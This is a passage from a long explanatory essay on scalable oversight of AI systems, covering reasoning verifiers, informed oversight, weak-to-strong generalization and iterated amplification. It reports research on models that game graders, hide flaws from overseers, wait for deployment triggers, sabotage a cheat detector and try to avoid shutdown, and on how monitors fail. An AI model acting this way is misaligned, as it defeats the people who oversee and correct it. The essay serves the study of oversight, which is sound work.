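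This limits a popular way of reducing k, thinking hard only about difficult cases. The verifier in *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) makes several quick checks and starts a slow one only if they leave the verdict unclear. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) likewise favours a non-reasoning judge wherever it would reach the same verdict as a reasoning one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this idea by passing a classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model. This saved money, but with the cheaper language models it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the thresholds with hindsight.

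### Training a verifier that reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek has used a reasoning judge in large-scale training. No program can check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a *verifier*, a reasoning model that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a first batch of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

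This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the flaws the verifier listed were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores did not become less accurate.

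The policy is a *prover* that writes a proof and then assesses it. If the verifier gives the proof a score s, the prover gives itself s′, and q is the quality of the self-assessment, the reward is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the prover accurately describes the flaws, and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. The prover therefore gets the most reward by finding and repairing flaws before it finishes. This moves part of the checking into the prover, which is another reason its answers get longer.

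As the prover improved, its proofs began to contain errors that the verifier missed in a single reading. To label these proofs, the team ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier confirm any problems it reported. A proof received a low score if enough confirmed analyses agreed on it, and full marks if no reading found a real problem. The team sent the remaining proofs to human experts or left them out, and trained the next verifier on the labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

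This is close to the arrangement that Christiano described to Dai. The repeated readings are the overseer, and the verifier is a stand-in that uses less compute. But the overseer gets its strength from repetition rather than from splitting the proof, since each call reads the whole proof. Huang and colleagues consider this wasteful, because finer checks found errors with fewer tokens.

DeepSeek also used the compute-intensive process after training, on the hardest problems. Writing N solutions and checking each M times takes N(1 + M) long generations, according to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025). DeepSeek's search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,160 generations per problem, and then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. With this search, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where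 the best human score was 90, and fully solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems, according to the team's own experts. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3.2, a later general model, uses a similar procedure with 64 checks per proof.

Mathematical proofs have an advantage over a bus report because experts mostly agree on what counts as an error in a proof. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) points out that some problems are easier to solve than to verify. For those problems, a reasoning verifier may need more compute than the policy.

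### Long runs as lessons for the next model

Some people see the amount of compute that long reasoning takes as a reason to return to amplification. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He distinguishes between using compute for long reasoning when answering users and using it during training. A developer could let a fast model reason at length, train a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Ord traces the idea partly to Christiano, and his main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned only Go. Within 72 hours of training, it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

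Commentators made a similar argument about o1 in early 2025. They suggested that much of its value lay in producing training data, since each problem it solved could become an example for its successor once the dead ends were removed. A lab might then keep its most expensive models private and release only cheaper ones distilled from them. Sceptics asked where the feedback would come from on tasks such as summarising a book, which have no external objective like the one in Go.

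Some laboratories train on long runs. DeepSeek's labelling process is the best-documented case, and Deep Cogito and the developers of GLM-4.5 also trained new models on the outputs of stronger or slower versions. The evidence is thinner for the largest American laboratories. Ord mentions only suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 with the help of many runs of o1.

Ord calls the loop a plausible route to much more powerful systems, but says it isn't clear whether it would work. It may level off quickly, need ever larger models to absorb each round, or take too much time per round. AlphaGo Zero also shows that distillation can fail to capture much of the gain from search. After 40 days of training, its network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional. The network had stopped getting better at predicting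 the search, although the search was still far stronger.

When distillation does work, it restores the arrangement that reasoning models disrupted, in which a slow process oversees a fast policy. If the policy can write a report in 1,000 tokens instead of 100,000, a tree of 100 such calls has a k of 100 again. But the distilled policy is also a better starting point for long reasoning, and developers whose customers will pay for better answers have little reason to stop it from thinking for a long time.

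In mathematics, a developer who trains on long runs can discard those that end in a wrong answer. For bus reports, somebody or something has to choose which of 100 long attempts the next model should learn from, and a decomposed overseer could do that. Grading all 100 attempts would take 10 million tokens with quick calls, as many as writing them, and a billion with slow calls.

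## Can the overseer judge a model that knows more than it does?

More compute lets an overseer think harder about a bus report, but it may not help if the overseer lacks a fact the policy has. Suppose the policy was trained on the maintenance records of thousands of bus fleets and learned that a certain charger wears batteries out early in damp depots. Suppose it then recommends that charger for a damp depot because the low price makes the report look better. An overseer with 100 times the compute but without those records may find the report well argued and give it a high grade.

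Paul Christiano called the ability to prevent this *informed oversight*. An informed overseer can work out everything the policy knows about how good a proposed action is. The *capability gap* is how far the policy exceeds its overseer on the task being judged, so it includes both skill and knowledge. Amplification was supposed to close the skill gap by giving the overseer many copies of the policy, but it is less clear that this closes the knowledge gap.

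### The copied painting and the guarded network

In Christiano's first example, a user asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs only one picture to copy, but the overseer would have to check every existing picture to rule out copying, so even an overseer much smarter than the agent can give the copy full marks. If the agent looked up the picture while working, the overseer can find that in a log, but no log shows the source if the agent memorised the picture during training.

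Dai didn't see why original art mattered and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano's other example is an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer sees every bit that the agent sees but learns almost nothing from bits it can't interpret. The developer rewards the agent when no attack seems to have happened, so the agent can earn the reward either by stopping attacks or by leaving the network in a state where attacks go unnoticed.

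Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. An agent A produces an output y, and the overseer B gives it a reward B(y). The true value of y to B is U(y). Training A on B(y) is as good as training it on U(y) only if A can't predict where the two differ. A may be able to predict this even if B is smarter, because A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has.

Two of the examples there differ in whether A can easily prove that its output is acceptable, which matters for decomposition. In the first, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B wants to know whether the entries fit some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle, but its own solutions mostly don't match A's entries. A commenter pointed out that A can settle the question by showing the rest of its solution. In the second, B wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain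 one. A short proof can show that a picture contains a hidden message, but no short proof can show that it doesn't.

### Why knowing less creates a dilemma

Christiano requires the overseer to know every particular thing the policy knows, which is a stronger requirement than being smarter overall. The overseer doesn't have to understand how the policy works. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, although running it is much easier than working out the line by hand.

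The argument that a developer needs this has four premises:

1. Training on large amounts of data gives the policy knowledge that helps it choose good actions.
2. A decomposed overseer reasons explicitly, by splitting questions and combining answers. It can study the same data, but nobody has shown that explicit reasoning recovers everything that training extracted.
3. If the overseer rewards only actions whose good effects it can foresee, the policy has no incentive to use the rest of its knowledge. A rival's model, trained on results, will use that knowledge and perform better.
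4. If the overseer also rewards actions that merely seem to have worked, training favours whatever produces that impression, including actions that the policy knows are harmful.

The developer then has to choose between an uncompetitive model and one that training can push towards deception.

This can happen even if the policy isn't trying to deceive. As Dai pointed out, training also reinforces an unrelated line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. An overseer that reads the agent's reasoning for signs of a plot won't find one, because the search for flaws happened during training, not in that reasoning.

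### The action that works for reasons nobody can state

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give low grades to actions it didn't understand. That would hold the policy back for a while, but the next round of amplification would produce a better overseer.

Christiano replied with the example of an action X that has good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. For instance, buses might last longer when drivers follow a charging routine that no engineer can explain. An overseer that insists on understanding why an action works will never allow X. By the time amplification has made the overseer capable enough to explain X, the policy will have found a more sophisticated action, Y, that the new overseer understands no better than the old one understood X. Christiano thought that people also rely heavily on regularities they can't explain.

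Dai then suggested that the overseer didn't need a reason and could approve X after seeing evidence that it works. Christiano agreed that a competitive overseer can't do without reasoning like "things like X have worked before", but said that it brings the danger back. Dai answered that people face the same danger without any AI. Somebody with a faulty attack detector might try several defences and keep the one after which the detector stops raising alarms, even though that defence only misled the detector. This weakens the claim that the problem is special to training, though a training run tries far more actions than a person does, so it is much more likely to find one that fools the detector.

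Christiano said the overseer can't judge an action by asking how much it would approve if it had thought of the action itself. He argued that someone who reasons their way to a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works, while someone who receives a plan from a powerful search may not. The overseer also can't sort actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, because it foresees some consequences of any action and misses others.

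Dai's strongest point was that lobbyists and spies can mislead politicians partly because they have more information and time, whereas in amplification the overseer sees everything the policy sees and has more computing power. Another researcher conceded that the comparison with lobbyists and spies was imperfect, and said the worry came mainly from having no argument that training would turn out well. The fairest reading seems to be that the dilemma identifies a missing guarantee but doesn't show that oversight will fail.

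### Paying the policy to explain itself

The agent could supply the missing facts along with its action. Christiano suggested rewarding it for the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative its explanation was. But an explanation that reveals a flaw lowers the evaluation, so the agent does better by hiding the flaw or choosing actions that are easy to explain.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposed an overseer that grades each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations. It then rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time the bus policy recommends the damp-depot charger, the policy gets a good grade for the recommendation and a further reward for revealing the problem. If it makes the recommendation again, both rewards are low. Because each report is a separate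 episode, the policy gains nothing by withholding the information for a later report.

Saunders listed several difficulties with his scheme. The agent earns the reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. It may also be able to carry out a deceptive strategy long before it can explain the strategy well enough for the overseer to recognise other cases of it, and some strategies may have no explanation that generalises. He proposed the scheme for comment and reported no experiment.

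### Measuring oversight across a gap

Studies of debate in 2024, by Kenton and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, had found that a judge can become more accurate by hearing from a stronger model. They tested only a few models, according to Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who set out to measure how success depends on the gap. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

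1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. From the fitted lines they calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
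|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, detection faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, escapers barely | 9.4% |

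Success falls further when the overseen system starts out more capable. The debate result is the most encouraging, but it has two limits. On one of the four question sets, neither side's skill changed much with ability, and the game assumes that the two debaters actually oppose each other.

The backdoor game comes closest to Christiano's problem, because the attacker knows which input triggers the flaw and the overseer doesn't. Even the strongest attackers barely won half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% probably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the models in the experiment. More capable attackers did better because their backdoors worked more often, and working backdoors were no harder to spot. But the programs were short, and a person would often find their flaws obvious.

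Engels and colleagues also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Amplification relies on a similar hope, that training moves slowly enough for some version of the overseer to keep up. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table below applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both the overseer and the model it oversees.

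| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable opponent | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Increasing a model's capability in small steps helps only when the overseer already has an advantage over the model, and then only slightly. If the two are evenly matched, small steps make failure more likely. Amplification uses compute to give the overseer an advantage at each step, so its success depends much more on the size of that advantage than on the size of the steps.

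### A small judge with good records

A larger judge isn't always much better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models of different sizes as weak annotators to predict which of two answers people preferred. A model with 0.5 billion parameters agreed with the human labels 62.5% of the time, and one 14 times larger agreed 65.7% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

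How the developer divides the judging can matter more. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *FormalJudge* with judges that check the records of AI agents. A language model splits the user's instructions into small factual questions, answers them from the record, and writes the rules that connect the answers. A solver, a program that does logic, then works out whether the agent obeyed. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total, so the solver accepts the budget but rejects the dates.

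Claude Opus 4.5 was on average 16.6% more accurate as a judge when it used this method than when it judged the whole record. Zhou and colleagues also report that a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Accuracy here means agreement with a majority vote of three leading models, so any deception that fooled all three would be labeled honest.

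The small judge could do this because the larger agents had more skill but little private knowledge. If an agent invents a result after a tool fails, the failure is still in the record, and the judge only has to compare the record with the agent's claim. The solver ignores the agent's explanations, which removes one way of persuading the judge. But the solver can't repair a badly written rule. The rule in the Paris example requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, so a booking from 20 March would pass even though it breaks the user's instruction.

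### Verifiers from another family

If the danger is that the policy knows something its overseer doesn't, the overseer should have different knowledge from the policy, so a smaller model from the same family is a poor choice. In *CritICL* (2026), small and large models from the same family had very similar rankings of their most common kinds of mistakes, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama.

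Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a model from another family could notice errors without being stronger. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer without writing anything. They then calculate how surprising the answer was to the second model:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each of the answer's T tokens. If the first model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a verifier that expects 1941 gives "1942" a low probability.

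The signal was scored by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more surprising than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, it averaged 73%, compared with about 60% for a signal based on the first model's own uncertainty. The score had almost no correlation with the accuracy gap between the two models (about 0.1). The best pair in the selected results was Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, a model of equal size, which scored 90%.

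The study didn't test the case that matters most for oversight, a verifier that knows less than the model it checks, because every verifier was at least as accurate as its model. Qwen-7B and OLMo-7B are the same size, but Qwen-7B answered 72% of those questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the signal averaged 78% for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small one. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the signal scored 42%, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana think that equally knowledgeable models often lack the same facts.

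Surprise would also make a bad training reward. A policy rewarded for unsurprising answers will learn to write what the verifier already expects, and including true facts that the verifier lacks would lower its reward. In an audit, where nobody trains on the signal, disagreement between model families is a useful reason to look closer, and checking for it takes very little compute.

### Pooling experts who each know one field

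Human overseers have the same problem when a question spans several specialities. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the illness isn't heart disease. Their method uses multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out.

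A model that answers correctly never picks the option that was ruled out. A model that answers wrongly picks it one time in K − 1, because the specialist was random. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q at 92%, accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2, or 76%, and nobody had to know any of the correct answers. However, this estimate is noisier than one based on true answers. To match the precision of a set of true answers, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.6 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

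In experiments by Yin and colleagues, exclusions alone gave an accuracy of 68.8% on medical abstracts, close to the 70.4% from true labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, exclusions gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while true labels gave 19.4%. They produced the exclusions from answer keys without involving specialists, who would sometimes be unsure or disagree about where their fields end.

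The same formula could supply a reward for individual answers. With four options, a policy could get −2 when the specialist rules out its answer and 1 otherwise. A correct answer always gets 1, and a wrong one gets 0 on average (1 two thirds of the time, −2 one third of the time). Yin and colleagues used their estimates to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, not to train a policy this way. The designs the search found beat hand-made ones on three question sets.

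Pooling works here because the task's designer divided the possible answers among the fields. A grid engineer, a battery chemist and a timetable planner could each rule out errors in a bus plan in the same way, but perhaps none of them would be responsible for checking whether a particular charger wears out batteries early in damp depots.

### Knowledge that doesn't divide

A tree of weaker reasoners can judge an output when the evidence is available and the policy can point to it. Examples of such evidence are the rest of the Sudoku grid, the failed tool call in an agent's record, and the source behind a claim about bus prices. Each leaf needs little knowledge, and the developer can reward the policy for supplying what the leaves need. Even the pattern in the maintenance records can be checked in parts once somebody states it. One set of calls can find the damp depots, another can look up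 the chargers, and a last call can compare how long the batteries lasted.

Without that statement, the overseer has to guess which of many possible patterns to test, which is harder than checking a stated one. A policy whose reward depends on the pattern staying hidden has no incentive to reveal it. It may also be unable to, since a model can learn to predict battery wear without being able to say how. Splitting "will this battery last?" into smaller questions doesn't recover the answer if none of the smaller answers contains the needed knowledge. Related cases include long arguments whose flaws neither side can locate and many of the judgement calls in AI safety research.

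Claims that something is absent are difficult for another reason. To confirm that a picture is original, a decomposition tree would need a leaf comparing it with each existing picture. Similarity searches, or an opponent rewarded for finding the original, can greatly reduce the number of comparisons, but failing to find a match doesn't prove that none exists.

When an overseer can't access what the policy knows, it can still check how accurate the policy's predictions have been. It could ask the policy to predict battery wear for fleets whose results the policy has never seen, and trust its predictions about the new depots if those prove accurate. This requires results that arrive in time, and a battery may take many years to wear out. The test also measures how well the policy predicts when it has no reason to mislead anyone. In the bus report, it has a reason to mislead because a cheap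 charger improves its grade.

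## Does the trained model keep the alignment of the process that trained it?

Suppose the overseer of the bus reports knows everything the policy knows, and all its grades are fair. A developer can open the decomposition tree and read why claim 17 failed. The policy offers nothing comparable, because it is a very large set of numbers that turns a question into a report in one pass. The case for trusting it is therefore an inference: the overseer is aligned with the developer's intentions, and the overseer trained the policy, so the policy is aligned too. That inference needs four premises:

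1. The signal is right, meaning that the tree rewards or demonstrates what the developer wants.
2. Training optimises the signal, so the policy does come to do well by it.
3. The policy generalises as intended to questions and situations that training didn't include.
4. Errors don't compound when the policy becomes part of the next overseer.

*Outer alignment* is the match between the signal and the developer's wishes. *Inner alignment* is the match between the signal and what the model ends up trying to do. A bus policy might learn to write reports that are true and complete, or to write whatever a search engine can confirm. Both rules earn the same reward for cities with good public records. They lead to different reports for a city that publishes nothing, and the tree's records don't show which rule the policy learned.

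### Copying the tree or earning its approval

Hubinger reaches different conclusions about outer alignment for imitation and for reward. Imitation has a known target, the enormous tree of people consulting one another. A developer can choose and instruct those people, though some may still go wrong, by accident or on purpose. When the reward is human approval, each model is trained to win approval from a human who consults an older model, which was trained the same way. The limit of this process is a tree with approval-trained models between the humans. Hubinger thinks a guarantee about such a tree would be very hard to get, because any of those models may have learned to game its judge.

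One possible fix is for the human to write an answer first and then grade the model's answer by how close it comes. In theory, this turns training on approval back into imitation. Hubinger doubts that it works in practice, because the human still reads the model's answer, and reading it may change their idea of what counts as close.

Reward also affects inner alignment. A policy trained for approval gains directly from fooling its judge, so it may become more prone to deception or harder to inspect. Hubinger allows that the opposite could happen, because a policy that learns to be helpful may also make the amplified overseer a better inspector. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) subjectively rates the main model's incentive to exploit the models that help train it as low under imitative amplification and high under debate and recursive reward modelling. It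 rates the main model's ability to exploit them as higher under imitative amplification, but the overall risk as medium, compared with high for the other two methods.

Christiano thought a developer would have to move from imitation to reinforcement learning to compete. Hubinger told Dai that he was more sceptical of this move than Christiano was. Christiano also argued that a policy will at some point lack the capacity to copy its overseer. Dai replied that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child.

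Another participant thought the two methods were less distinct than Hubinger suggested, because the people in the tree may themselves have to search for the answer that looks best. Hubinger's safety argument seems to me the stronger one for tasks that a tree can do without such a search.

### What a student takes from its teacher

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* bear on whether a policy absorbs its overseer's faults. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong model often beat its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level supervisor. Explanations include the student's ability to represent more than its teacher, stronger regularisation (a penalty that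 favours simpler solutions), and stopping training before the student absorbs all of the teacher's errors.

The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. Anthropic reports that most baseline methods close only about 20% of the gap between the supervisor's score and this ceiling on test sets it designed to be hard to game. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student trained with one of these methods scores about 66%. Using several supervisors helps a little. In *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025), each new weak model concentrates on the tokens that earlier ones got wrong, and the group labels hard questions together. This improved the strong student by up to 3.2% on familiar data and 2.28% on harder questions from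 another dataset.

These results could be both good and bad for alignment, because a student that doesn't copy all of its teacher's mistakes may also fail to pick up some of its good judgement. Burns and colleagues suggested that the student falls back on whatever its earlier training made easy to learn, which may or may not be what the overseer intended. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that the student could in principle fit its training data better by learning to model the teacher's mistakes. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that when a student trains to match a weak teacher's outputs, the optimum is to reproduce the teacher, or a target derived from it. More thorough training on that objective would therefore bring the teacher's faults back.

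Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student inherits. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it learns, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. In the simplest case, with error measured as the mean square,

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = A + inherited part

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A. Suppose the supervisor's error of 5 consists of a large part, 4, and a small part, 1, and A is 2. A student that filters out the large part has an error of 3, and one that inherits it has an error of 6. The two cases call for opposite decisions about the same supervisor, although its accuracy is identical in both.

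This account helps to explain why a tree's regular mistakes, such as never checking depot costs, do more harm than scattered ones. A policy can easily learn to leave out depots, but it is more likely to filter out scattered misjudgements about individual claims because they form no pattern. The supervisors' answers alone may not show which kind of mistake they contain. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor's answers are the same in both, but the supervisor worth learning from differs. Without some correct labels, any method for deciding whether a student will beat its supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two. A few trusted answers can be enough to decide. The proofs cover linear learners, not the fine-tuning of a language model, so they are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the size of its effect.

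### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Misaligned behaviour may pass to the policy even if a developer inspects the tree and removes bad training examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. They reported that misaligned behaviour could pass on in the same way, mainly between models with the same starting weights.

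Amplification usually meets that condition, because the policy trains on answers from copies of itself. The channel wouldn't introduce a new fault, but it could preserve one that the policy already has. Checking the training answers leaf by leaf would find nothing wrong.

The effect seems to be fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two open models, with 10,000 examples per run. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose size a number called the rank controls. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation:

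| Training set-up (LoRA rank) | Test | Replies naming the wolf (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 8.9 |
| Prompt naming Qwen (2) | Same prompt | 1.0 |
| Prompt naming Qwen (32) | Same prompt | 50.4 |
| Prompt naming Qwen (256) | Same prompt | 22.0 |
| Prompt naming ChatGPT (8) | Same prompt | 97.9 |
| Prompt naming ChatGPT (8) | Prompt naming Qwen | 0.9 |

Turning the add-on off at the single word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. The effect is therefore less of a risk than the 2025 result suggested for a developer who trains all of a policy's weights on varied prompts. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public, so Nief and colleagues can't say whether the same explanation holds there. An audit could also easily miss a trait that, as in the table, appears in 98% of replies under one prompt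 and 1% under another.

### From exploiting a grader to wider misbehaviour

Policies learn to exploit graders that check claims and rubrics, for instance by padding their reports. Several experiments suggest that bad behavior learned in one task can spread to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model also began to give harmful advice and express hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

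*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of a tree that grades reports. Its models were trained on about a thousand answers that exploit the stated grading method on harmless tasks such as writing a poem. They then exploited graders in new settings and, given a choice, preferred a grader that knew less. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misbehaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

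In both projects the model learned from examples that people had selected for the purpose, and such narrow training can leave unusually strong traces. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied training closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real training environments where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour got worse at about the same time. When asked to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks.

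When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the cheating largely stopped spreading to other behaviour. The policy therefore seems to generalise from how training frames an exploit as well as from the exploit itself. This makes a flaw in the decomposition tree more serious than the loss in report quality, because the policy may learn that deceiving graders is the sort of thing it does. Nobody seems to have tested whether exploiting a claim checker spreads as cheating on programming tests did. Overstating what a source supports may be a less clear case of cheating than faking a test result.

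### Errors from round to round

In iterated amplification, the trained policy answers subquestions for the next overseer, so its faults can return as training targets. A simple model shows what decides whether they grow. Let e be the policy's error rate in one round, a the number of errors in the next set of targets for each error in the policy, and d the new error that distillation adds. The next round's error rate is roughly

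a·e + d

while the rates are small. Starting from an error rate of 1%, with d also at 1%:

| Errors in the targets per error in the policy (a) | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the tree corrects half) | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 (errors pass through) | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 (each answer needs two correct replies) | 3% | 15% | 63% |

Over many rounds, the error settles at d/(1 − a) if a is below 1 and keeps rising otherwise. The 2018 tasks stayed out of the bottom row because X mastered each level almost completely before relying on it, and because distillation can remove errors as well as add them. Checking the same subquestion several times within a tree can also lower a. Christiano called this *reliability amplification*, and it works only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent.

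Richard Möhn, whom Christiano funded, tried to find out whether amplification needs that extra step. He took the code from the 2018 experiments and deliberately introduced failures into the overseer. In his first runs, with a tiny model on easy tasks, the policy became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This fits the idea that a student model filters out scattered errors. Möhn said that the runs yielded few insights and that his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He planned to repeat the test with reinforcement learning, which can reward a policy for seeking out the overseer's failures, but he left the field in 2020 before finishing.

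Errors of judgement may behave differently from errors of fact. If the policy gives reliability slightly too little weight against cost, every copy in the next tree does the same, and a vote among the copies won't correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, made a stronger version of this argument about imitating a trustworthy person. He argued that the copies would be imperfect, and that at the scale needed to make them useful, their imperfections would be fatal. Hubinger agreed that a model is not safe to amplify, and probably not safe to train at all, if the only guarantee is that it appears to behave like the person. He proposed inspecting the model as well as its answers to provide a further guarantee.

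### Letting the overseer inspect the model during training

Under Hubinger's proposal, the policy M keeps learning to imitate Amp(M). Each time the target changes, Amp(M) also checks M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. It uses *transparency tools*, which partly reveal how a model works internally, and searches for inputs that make M misbehave. The tree then includes questions such as "what is this part of the network doing?" as well as those about sources and depots.

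Behaviour alone can't provide the guarantee. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's fuller account, considers a model that has behaved acceptably every time so far. If t is the number of checked outputs, d the number after release, and every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one unacceptable output after release is

d / (t + d + 1)

With 100,000 faultless reports in training and a million for users, the formula gives 91%. This falls to about 1% only if the developer checks 100 times as many reports as users will request. The formula also assumes that the reports in training and in use are of the same kind. But a deceptive model could wait for a sign that training is over, such as a date or the published factors of RSA-2048, the number from the debate example. No tester can write an input containing those factors today, though the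 model could recognise them at once.

Hubinger therefore adopts Christiano's suggestion that the tester describe a kind of situation without constructing it. The overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. For the bus policy, the description might be "a city whose staff will not check the figures". To estimate the model's behaviour in a situation that nobody can stage, the overseer has to look inside the model.

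The overseer consists partly of the model it inspects, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own inspection. Hubinger proposes using an earlier version that the developer still trusts. If the inspection finds a fault, a binary search through saved versions locates where it began, in about ten inspections for 1,000 versions, and training restarts from just before that point. The search works only if the fault stays visible once it appears. The inspection must also be good enough to catch a model that is hiding something. The amplified overseer is at least as strong as the model that M was trained to imitate, but M may have become stronger than that model by compressing what it does. Even an overseer stronger than M could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger hoped that the overseer could look for a simpler property that rules deception out, such as *myopia*, which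 here means that the model tries only to meet a fixed standard for its present answer, without aiming at that answer's later consequences.

Dai asked how many model calls such an inspection would take, and how anyone could know that it covers every kind of attack. Hubinger called this a very open question. He expected training to be slow and continuous enough that some earlier version could oversee the present one, while Dai thought future training methods might make sudden jumps.

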